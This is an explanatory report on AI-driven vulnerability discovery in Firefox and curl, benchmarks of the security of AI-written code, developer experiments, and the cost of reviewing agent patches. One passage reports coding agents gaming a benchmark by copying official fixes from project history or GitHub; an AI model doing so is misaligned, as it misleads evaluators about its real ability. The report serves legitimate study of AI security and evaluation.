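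Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Earlier experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, had produced too many false alarms. The new system tells a model that a particular file contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The system runs the test and can drop any suspected bug it can't reproduce. In April, Mozilla used the system with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners.

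Anthropic also searches open-source projects and pays six outside firms to reproduce findings before it reports them. By November 2, 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, and the firms had reviewed about a sixth of them (Anthropic, 2026). Projects can also enroll in a scanning service. One that did is curl, a data-transfer program and library that Apple and many others build into their operating systems. Stenberg describes the result in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

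| Search | Source | What held up | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic | 22 vulnerabilities among 112 reports | Most of the 112 in the next release |
| Firefox with Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mozilla | 271 vulnerabilities; fewer than 15 false alarms from the whole system | All 271 |
| Open-source projects with Claude models, to November 2, 2026 | Anthropic | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed findings (94.2%) | 629 of 5,087 reported |
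| curl with Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | Stenberg | 5 vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs among 45 reports | 30 of 41 when Stenberg wrote |

The 94.2% in the third row roughly matches the share of curl reports that described a real problem, which was 41 of 45 (91%). The 11% for curl is much lower because it counts only the reports that were judged to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the outside firms' figure includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The curl project had also just become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability. One of the 45 reports was completely wrong, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the report described.

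Severity is even more open to dispute. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but the figures come from Anthropic's records.

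Only 12% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported to open-source projects have a patch. Some reports are recent, but several maintainers have asked the company to slow down because they need more time to write patches. Mozilla fixed its 271 vulnerabilities much faster, with more than 100 people contributing code.

### What unfounded reports cost curl

Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and leads its development, used to be one of the best-known critics of AI-written vulnerability reports. The project paid rewards for valid reports, and during 2025 it received a large number of invalid ones. Stenberg says in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* that fewer than one report in twenty was valid. Some described functions that didn't exist. Others flagged a common C function just because people can misuse it. The reports were long and detailed, and a maintainer had to check each one by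 hand. The project ended its reward program on February 1, 2026.

A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about an invented function, because a text search shows that the function isn't there. Plausible reports take longer. Suppose someone uses one prompt to generate a report that a function copies a name into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length, so a long name could overflow it. The function has no length check, but the functions that call it may all check the length first. To refute the report, the maintainer has to show that no input can cause the overflow, by finding every caller and following each one back to where the name enters the program. This takes more work than generating the report.

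A proof of concept moves that work to the person making the claim. The maintainer runs it and, if nothing happens, can ask for one that works. If the report is right, developers can also turn the proof of concept into a test for the fix. Stenberg now tells people to include a proof of concept in their reports and to begin with a short paragraph written by a human.

If checking a report takes an hour and one in twenty is valid, maintainers spend 20 hours for each real vulnerability before they start fixing it. After the project reopened its reporting page in March 2026, about 15–16% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). At an hour per report, each real vulnerability now takes six or seven hours of checking.

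But the number of reports also doubled, so the project had roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities to deal with as when one in twenty was valid. Each real vulnerability needs a fix, a test and a public advisory, whereas a false report needs no more work once someone has refuted it. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg, quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026), was working longer hours than ever before. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July. Since October 26, they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that others can help assess and fix them. This also gives attackers more time to exploit them before a fix comes out.

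Stenberg's opinion of the reports has changed too. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a February talk in which Stenberg complained about junk reports but said that AI tools could find flaws other tools had missed. By November, Stenberg wrote that junk reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report involved AI. The new reports are usually accurate and often include a good proof of concept, but they are too long, and many concern option combinations that real users are unlikely to try. Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore them, because a real vulnerability endangers users whoever or whatever found it.

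### When a search finds nothing

If a strong model searches a program and finds no vulnerability, the odds that a particular flaw is absent are multiplied by 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the chance that the search finds the flaw if the program has it. This assumes the search raises no false alarms. The systems in DARPA's final together found 86% of the planted flaws, so a clean result from all of them would multiply the odds by about seven. But planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones that have survived for years.

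Repeat searches of Firefox suggest a much lower *d*. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in February, and about two months later Mythos Preview found another 271. Some of the bugs Mozilla has described were 15 or 20 years old, so they were already there during the first search. If all 271 were, the first search found at most 22 of 293, or 7.5%. With *d* = 0.075, a clean result multiplies the odds by only 1.08.

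Mozilla credits its improved search system as well as the newer model, and the two searches didn't cover exactly the same code. The security consultant Davi Ottenheimer ran two cheaper Claude models for two minutes and reported eight vulnerabilities, two of which matched Mythos findings, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Ottenheimer also criticized Mozilla for not publishing a proper comparison between models. Running the older and newer models with the same system on the same old version of Firefox would provide one.

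Even when a weak search finds nothing, that is good evidence that a program doesn't have many flaws of the kind the search can find. If a program has 100 flaws and a search has a 7.5% chance of finding each, independently, the search finds none of them only 0.04% of the time. With ten flaws, it finds none 46% of the time, so an empty result is poor evidence against a few flaws. It is also poor evidence against kinds of flaws that the model rarely recognizes.

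The search method also affects whether a model finds a vulnerability. SC Media reports that Claude found nothing when it fuzzed and manually analyzed GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. Claude then looked through the project's earlier security fixes and found a vulnerability.

Developers can make a clean result more convincing by planting flaws, as DARPA did, and measuring how many the search finds. They can also read the model's logs. After several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects, Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. The logs show that models tried many times to escape in the same way and failed each time because of that change. These failed attempts are better evidence than an empty report because they show that the search reached the defense and why it got no further.

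### Whether defenders can find all the bugs

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the browser's defects "finite" and says that defenders can finally find them all. Mozilla says it hasn't seen an AI-found bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which suggests that the models aren't uncovering an endless supply of flaws too obscure for people to find. Defenders can also remove whole groups of bugs at once, as Mozilla did with the shared objects, and can search code before release, when attackers usually can't see it. Open-source projects mostly lack this last advantage.

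So far, newer searches keep finding more vulnerabilities. Firefox 159, released in October 2026, fixed 167, of which 108 were high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported finds by a newer OpenAI model. These totals don't show whether fewer vulnerabilities remain to be found. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Firefox now has a faster release cycle and publishes a separate advisory for each memory error that Mozilla finds itself. Some of the bugs may also be new.

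A search of curl with Mythos produced five findings, only one of which was a vulnerability, but more vulnerabilities turned up later. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the September release came with ten new vulnerability announcements and the October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. One of the 22, found by Anthropic's scanner, was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. Anthropic's next 45 reports contained nothing that curl rated above low. This may mean the serious flaws are running out, but it is only one batch of reports, less than two months after a serious find.

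Holley's argument holds for a program that never changes, but curl's developers merge about ten changes a day. Suppose developers add *n* flaws a month, and a monthly search finds a share *s* of all the flaws present, which the developers fix at once. The number of flaws just before each search settles at *n*/*s*. If *n* is 10 and *s* is one half, there are 20 flaws before each search and 10 after it. A better model that finds 90% would leave about one after each search. Scanning each patch before release, as Mozilla plans to do, would also reduce *n*. So defenders may be able to keep the number of flaws very low without reaching zero.

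The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that developers fix everything at once. Mozilla nearly did in April, but most open-source projects don't have 100 people to write patches. Each published fix also attracts people who use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby, as Stenberg has noticed in curl. Better searches protect users only if maintainers can fix the flaws before attackers find them with the same models.

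## Insecure AI suggestions and developers' confidence in them

The number of vulnerabilities maintainers have to fix depends partly on how often AI tools suggest insecure code and whether developers notice it. Researchers have to measure these separately, because an assistant that often suggests insecure code does little harm if developers catch it.

Pearce and colleagues published the best-known early measurement of insecure AI suggestions in 2022. They examined 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types, on tasks related to the most dangerous software weaknesses. About 40% had vulnerabilities, according to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026). But the study didn't check whether the programs worked, so a broken program could count as secure. A 2023 replication found that the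 share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

### Code that works and withstands an attack

Newer benchmarks count a solution only if it passes both functional and security tests. *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks, covering 28 kinds of backend (the part of a web application that runs on the server) in 14 frameworks each. Even the best of the 11 models originally tested rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure. Scores have risen since. *MACGen* (2026) reports 21.2% for GPT-4o and 58.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 on backend tasks with functional tests and expert-written attacks, though the Sonnet score was obtained with an added security method.

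SusVibes, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced, tests agents on large Python projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing what a program should do and accepting an AI's code with little review.) The researchers build each task from a vulnerability that a project has already fixed:

1. They go back to the version just before the fix.
2. One AI agent deletes the vulnerable feature, and another writes a request for that feature without mentioning the vulnerability.
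3. The agent being tested writes the feature.
4. The grader runs the project's functional tests, then security tests based on the ones that came with the fix.

One task asks for Django's `verify_password` function. If an account has no usable password, Django's own code performs a fake check so that the response takes about as long as usual. An agent's version returned immediately. It gave the right answer, but an attacker could find out which usernames exist by measuring its response times.

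In the first version of the benchmark, with 200 tasks, the agent that most often wrote working code did so for 61% of tasks, but only 10.5% of its solutions were also secure. Zhao and colleagues later revised tests that were too closely tied to the original fix. In the current version, with 186 tasks, the same agent scores 57.0% and 11.8%.

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, has run newer models on the original tasks. The table combines results from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

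| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Share of working code that is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 42% |
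| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |

Whether the gap has narrowed depends on the measure. Working code is about three times as likely to be secure as it was with Sonnet 4. But someone who merges everything that passes the functional tests would merge more vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1 than with Sonnet 4, because more of Fable 5.1's code works. Haynes describes the rise in the secure share of working code to about 42% as a step change from the roughly 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, but Opus 5 had already reached 44%. The two newest models in the table got more tasks right than Opus 5, but their working code was no safer. The table ends in September 2026 and leaves out Fable 5.2.

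### What these scores miss

Some agents found the official fix instead of working out their own. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) describes agents that searched the project's history or downloaded the corrected file from GitHub. In the worst case, an agent had copied 163 of 200 solutions, and excluding them cut its security score from 64% to 1.5%. Endor Labs now counts copied and memorized solutions as failures. This penalizes a model for remembering a fix it might also have worked out, and it affects the ranking. If memorized solutions count, Opus 5 scores 46.4% and Fable 5.1 41.3% (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*).

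The security tests fail some secure code and pass some insecure code. In a task from Jinja, a library for generating web pages, an agent's code correctly rejected a malicious input but failed because the test required the exact words "Spaces are not allowed" in the error message. Endor Labs found 21 such tasks and doesn't score them. A security test that checks for one historical flaw also won't detect a new one that the agent has introduced. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) was designed to catch new flaws too. It rebuilds tasks in C and C++ from the point in a project's history where a developer introduced a vulnerability.

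SusVibes also tells agents to follow good security practice, which many users wouldn't think to do. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) didn't mention security to the models. Their 450 tasks, in seven languages, come from 150 real vulnerabilities, and they favored the harder ones. Six recent models wrote working code for 73.6–91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, the best at writing secure code, wrote code that both worked and was secure for 25.1%.

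The results vary greatly by type of flaw. Across the six models, 34% of attempts were functional and secure when the risk was a memory error, and 24% when it was a misused file path, as in `read_user_file`. When the risk was revealing information to the wrong person, only one attempt in 144 was both. Wu and colleagues explain that carefully written code includes bounds checks anyway, whereas a rule about who may see which data isn't visible in the code.

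In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports archives of YAML text files. It wrote 33 checks, found and fixed a bug, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But its code read the files with a default setting that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary Java objects, and it failed all four security tests. A developer who saw the 33 successful checks would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

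Agents have scored much higher on other tasks. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 attempted 48 smaller tasks, and 86.7% of its solutions were both functional and secure. For six of the tasks, its solutions were insecure in all five attempts. Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application and attacked the results in 33 ways. The applications withstood 92–96% of the attacks when the agents used the framework FastAPI, but 73–75% when they used Next.js. About half of the difference came from protections that FastAPI provides automatically.

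These percentages come from tasks that each have a known opportunity to introduce a vulnerability, so they don't measure the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. If one request in 20 involved such an opportunity and the agent got half of those wrong, 2.5% of requests would introduce a vulnerability. A developer who makes ten requests a day would still get a vulnerability about every four working days.

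### Veracode's scores over time

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, gives models tasks that they can complete securely or insecurely and scans the results with its own analyzer. Trent (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* that Veracode had tested more than 100 models in four rounds by July 2026. The average pass rate was 56%, up from 55% a year earlier, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for the highest at 73%.

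An analyzer can score thousands of programs with little effort, which makes such a series practical. But it misses many vulnerabilities and raises false alarms, as earlier sections showed, and it doesn't check whether the code works. The average also depends on which models Veracode includes. Veracode has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code needs scanning, although that doesn't explain why its scores would rise.

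Its best score is nearly twice as high as the best score in Endor Labs' table, but the two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model can often pass a test for a textbook weakness by choosing a safer function, while a SusVibes task may require it to notice that a program's response time reveals which usernames exist. Scores in both series improved somewhat during 2026, but even the best models in each are still far from reliable.

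### Comparisons with code written by people

For SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which a human developer had already written a vulnerable version, so the results don't show that agents write less secure code than people. Those original human versions would score 0% for security on the benchmark. A fair comparison needs tasks that weren't selected for human failure, or people and models working on the same new task.

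*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyzes real sessions with coding agents, reports more vulnerabilities in agent-written code. The developers decided what to delegate, so the agents may have received riskier work. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) describes the findings on AI-assisted programming as fragmented, with results that vary by study design. Experiments that give an assistant to only some participants avoid the delegation problem and can also show what developers believe about their code.

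### Experiments with developers

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Some had an assistant based on an early OpenAI model, codex-davinci-002. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

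The other well-known early experiment, *Lost at C* (2022), found much less harm. Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C. According to Jost and colleagues, those with an AI assistant introduced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others.

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47 students and professionals | 58 students |
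| Task | Five security-related tasks | One data structure, a shopping list |
| Languages | Python, JavaScript and C | C |
| Assistant | codex-davinci-002 | code-cushman-001 |
| Main measure | Security of the answers, and belief in it | Rate of security bugs in the code |

The task may explain much of the difference. Security bugs in a C data structure are mostly ordinary memory mistakes, and a programmer has to avoid many of them just to make the list work. In a task built around security, insecure code can still work perfectly. The language may matter too, since another experiment with two C tasks also found no harm. Its 25 participants worked with or without Copilot, and those with Copilot wrote more secure code on the harder task. All three samples are small, so chance could explain some of the disagreement.

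Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a newer tool. They had 159 developers, mostly freelancers, write the registration, login and link-management functions of a website. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then checked each working solution for five kinds of flaw. The average security score out of five was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. The differences weren't statistically significant, but they are in the opposite direction from Perry's result.

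Gemini seemed to help most where a standard method exists. Without AI, 40% of the solutions stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% of those written with the free version of Gemini and 20% of those written with the paid version. But in every group, at least 93% of the solutions were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

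This experiment has weaknesses too. The researchers excluded 30 people who broke the rules about AI tools, and they scored only working solutions, of which the group with the free version had fewer. Both steps could have made the groups less comparable. Participants also used Gemini as a chatbot and said they adopted a little over half of its suggestions, whereas an agent that edits the project directly gives its user fewer chances to choose. In 41% of the cases in *SWE-chat*, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code. The agents asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns and rarely expressed uncertainty, so their users had little indication of which code to check.

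### Did the assistant cause overconfidence?

*SWE-chat* cites it as a general fact that developers who use AI assistants write less secure code and are more confident. Many readers go further and conclude that the assistants make developers overconfident, but that conclusion requires several inferential steps.

The claim that AI assistants make code less secure and developers more confident in it requires evidence of both effects. Perry's comparison supports the first for one early model and five tasks, but neither *Lost at C* nor the Gemini experiment found a significant reduction in security. On confidence, Jost and colleagues measured how highly participants rated their own skills in secure programming. The average ratings were similar, at 3.31 without AI and 3.44 and 3.57 with it, and people who rated themselves higher didn't write more secure code. But a rating of one's skills isn't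 a belief about a particular program, so this is only weak evidence against Perry's finding about confidence.

Even if both effects are real, group averages don't show how many people were overconfident. Suppose that of ten people without an assistant, six write secure code and four believe theirs is secure. Of ten people with an assistant, four write secure code and six believe theirs is secure. At least two people in the assistant group are overconfident, because only four of the six believers can be right. In the other group, the number could be anywhere from zero to four. So the assistant group could contain fewer overconfident people, even though it is more confident and less secure on average. Researchers have to compare each person's belief with that person's own code to find out.

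Developers may be confident in insecure suggestions because they trust the assistant's judgment about security, or just because the program runs. Perry and colleagues found that participants with security experience were less likely to trust and copy the assistant's output, which fits the first explanation, but these participants differed from the others in many ways. A warning about the assistant's error rate might help developers who trust its judgment, while those reassured by a running program may need to see an attack succeed.

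### Remedies while the code is being written

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues repeated their test on four models with one added sentence asking for an implementation "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Works, without and with the reminder | Works and is secure, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
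| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the one-sentence reminder made the code much more secure and barely affected whether it worked. Most of the models' solutions were still insecure, and the reminder hardly helped with information exposure because it didn't specify which data the owner wanted to keep private. Human reviewers responded similarly when researchers told them to look for security problems.

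More elaborate prompts have helped less. Zhao and colleagues had an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 name the likely weaknesses before writing any code, which required it to explain the risks. The share of solutions that were both functional and secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. The agent listed about seven types of weakness per task and often still missed the relevant one. Telling it the right type raised the share of functional and secure solutions to only 15.1%. These gains look small next to those in the table partly because the agent already had a general reminder in both conditions. In the test with 48 smaller tasks, a security prompt also lowered the share of working code, from 94.2% to 88.8%, while the share that was both functional and secure rose by about one percentage point.

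Checking code automatically can achieve more than a prompt. On the same 48 tasks, a system called SecGent, which has the model evaluate its own code, reached 93.3%, compared with 86.7% for Claude Code with the ordinary prompt. Ordinary scanners can help with recognizable patterns, but an agent that follows a false alarm may break working code, as happened with the Semgrep rule about server addresses. Asking several models for solutions has limited use. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested produced a secure solution, but a developer would still have to work out which solution was secure.

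Companies that train models can try to make the suggested code more secure. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that training an agent on examples of secure solutions mainly taught it to write working code and did not reliably make that code more secure. Training that explicitly targeted security did better.

There is less evidence about remedies aimed at developers. The experiments by Perry, Sandoval and Jost compared people with and without an assistant, so they don't show whether it would help to display a warning beside a risky suggestion or to require developers to explain code before accepting it. A general request to be careful is not enough. Everyone in the Gemini experiment received one, and nearly all of the working solutions were still vulnerable to forged requests.

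## Whether reviewing AI-written code costs less than writing it

Asking an agent for secure code takes one sentence, but somebody still has to check the result. A developer who knows the project might finish sooner by writing the code by hand.

### Adding up the costs

Delegating a task takes time to explain it, time to review the result and sometimes time to rework it. Some defects get past the review and cause harm later. Writing the code by hand takes writing time, and the developer's own mistakes cause harm too. Delegation is cheaper if

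*I* + *R* + *pF* + *qH* < *T*

Here *T* is the writing time, *I* the time for instructions, *R* the time for review, *p* the chance of rework and *F* the time rework takes. *H* is the harm from a missed defect, and *q* is how much delegation raises the chance of one. *q* is negative if the agent's code has fewer defects after review than the developer's own code would.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes to write by hand. Delegating it to an AI takes 5 minutes for instructions and 20 for review, plus a 40% chance of 30 minutes' rework, which adds 12 minutes on average. The expected total is 37 minutes, 23 fewer than writing by hand. But if delegating also raises the chance of missing a defect that takes eight hours to deal with by 5 percentage points, that adds another 24 minutes on average. The total is then 61 minutes, one more than writing by hand.

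In this example, the answer depends on *qH*, because the harm from a defect can vary a thousandfold, while review time on a task like this can vary by perhaps an hour. Delegation saves 23 minutes before counting missed defects, so it is worthwhile only if they add less than that in expected harm. For a defect that takes an hour to fix, a 5-point increase in *q* adds only 3 minutes. For a data leak that takes 100 hours of work to fix, a 0.4-point increase cancels the saving.

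The same numbers can be used to work out how long a review should take. If a missed defect takes eight hours to deal with later, ten more minutes of reading are worthwhile if they lower the chance of missing it by more than about 2 percentage points. People who skim a patch save time on *R* but may lose more time through *q*.

A developer's attention still limits output when several agents run at once. At 37 minutes of attention per task, a developer can finish about 13 tasks in an eight-hour day, even if the agents work instantly, compared with 8 by hand.

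### Where developers' time went

In an early study, *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers complete short tasks with GitHub Copilot, then watch recordings of their sessions and label what they had been doing. Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Activities that existed only because of Copilot, such as checking, editing and waiting for its suggestions, took 51.5% in total.

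When the programmers accepted a suggestion and put off checking it, they later edited it 53% of the time, compared with 18% when they had checked it first. Putting off the check often only delayed the work. But nobody in the study worked without Copilot, so these percentages don't show whether it saved time overall. The study also used the 2022 version, which suggested a few lines at a time, whereas an agent delivers a whole patch.

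METR, a research organization that studies AI capabilities, compared work with and without AI in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

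The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). So a developer's impression that AI saved time isn't good evidence that it did.

Screen recordings show that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Review alone doesn't explain the slowdown, because a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and removing 9% of that still leaves 108. A larger problem may have been that developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, so they often wrote instructions and checked code that they then threw away. In the 60-minute example, if the developer rejects half of the agent's patches and writes that code by hand, delegation takes an average of 25 + 30 = 55 minutes, not counting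 any harm from missed defects.

The setting also favored writing by hand. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial counted the developers' hours, including revisions after a colleague's review, but not the colleague's hours or the effects of defects found later.

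### Newer estimates, and why they disagree

Models have improved a lot since then, but the time they save has become harder to measure. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with late-2025 tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones finished 4% faster. The confidence intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so both include zero.

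METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

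A reanalysis of the data hints at how much the choice of task matters. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, so the 12% estimate may be too high. The reanalysis also can't estimate the speedup on tasks that developers never submitted.

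Another problem is that people who run several agents can't easily say how long each task took. METR tried to avoid this by analyzing 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR divided that by the time the person had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person at the top of the range ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

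METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound because the model's estimates were usually higher than people's own, and some of the work wasn't important enough for anyone to have done without AI. METR counted a ten-minute period as work only if the person typed at least one message in it, so half an hour of silent reading might not count at all. A factor of 13 means the person spent less than five minutes on work that would otherwise take an hour, so either they read very little of the code or the data leaves out some of their reading.

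Workers report larger speedups from AI than experiments have found. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work with AI were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times the value without it. This may be because people use AI to build things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an elaborate chart. Such a task would count as many hours saved but create little value. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in the first trial.

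Epoch AI, a research group, had three language models estimate how long each pull request merged into OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken without AI. By these estimates, 41 core contributors merged more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But on a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and the analysis excludes the time other people spent reviewing the code.

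None of these studies directly compares the time needed to review a patch with the time needed to write it. In METR's (2026) experiment, maintainers who judged patches for SWE-bench recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write a proper version from scratch, but METR's published results include neither figure.

The results are still relevant to rework. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success was judged by the benchmark's tests, but that task length fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the code. METR had to extrapolate to get these numbers, and the model is more than a year old. Still, someone who estimates *p* from test results alone is likely to set it too low.

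### When someone else does the reviewing

In the 60-minute example, one developer does everything. In a team, that developer might spend 5 minutes on instructions, send the patch to a colleague without reading it, and do any rework the colleague asks for. The developer then spends an average of 17 minutes instead of 60, but this apparent saving leaves out the colleague's 20-minute review and any time a third person may spend dealing with a failure at night.

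*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found signs that core developers of Microsoft's open-source projects shifted from writing code to reviewing it after Copilot's preview release in 2021. The study compared projects and developers using the programming languages Copilot officially supported at first with those using other languages. Less active contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own output, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), fell by 19%. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more rework.

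The extra reviewing seems too small to explain the whole drop in output. If core developers had split their time equally between reviewing and writing, 6.5% more reviewing would have taken up 6.5% of their writing time, which is less than the 19% drop in output. Each review may have become harder, or the developers may have written less code for other reasons. By contrast, Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a Harvard Business School working paper that found AI can lead open-source developers to spend less time on tasks such as reviewing contributions and more on writing code.

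Newer and much larger data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes a working paper in which the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton used records from 655 of its customers up to August 2026. They compared firms before and after they adopted coding agents:

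| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved tasks in the issue tracker | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time from the start of review to approval | +58.5% |
| Labor spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

A pull request can spend most of the time between submission and approval waiting, so the 56% increase in that time doesn't mean that people read for 56% longer. The labor figures are more useful for comparing the effort of reviewing and coding. If a team had spent 30 hours coding for every 10 hours reviewing, these changes would give it about 23 hours of coding and 14 of reviewing, or 37.5 hours instead of 40. It would also resolve 13.7% more tasks, which works out to about 21% more per hour. Total hours would rise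 for a team that already spent more than about half as much time reviewing as coding.

So for a typical team in this data, delegation probably saves labor, but much less than the increase in pull requests suggests. The steady number of bug reports implies that reviewers are keeping up, with some extra work. Woodruff cautions that firms that pay for such monitoring may be more disciplined than others, and that bug reports don't measure outages. In the economists' data, somebody who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so a firm can't quickly add review capacity by hiring.

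Other studies also find that reviewing limits the gains. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large increases in code writing led to smaller increases in released software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms use only about 2.5% more of it per unit of human work, because they still need people for the other steps.

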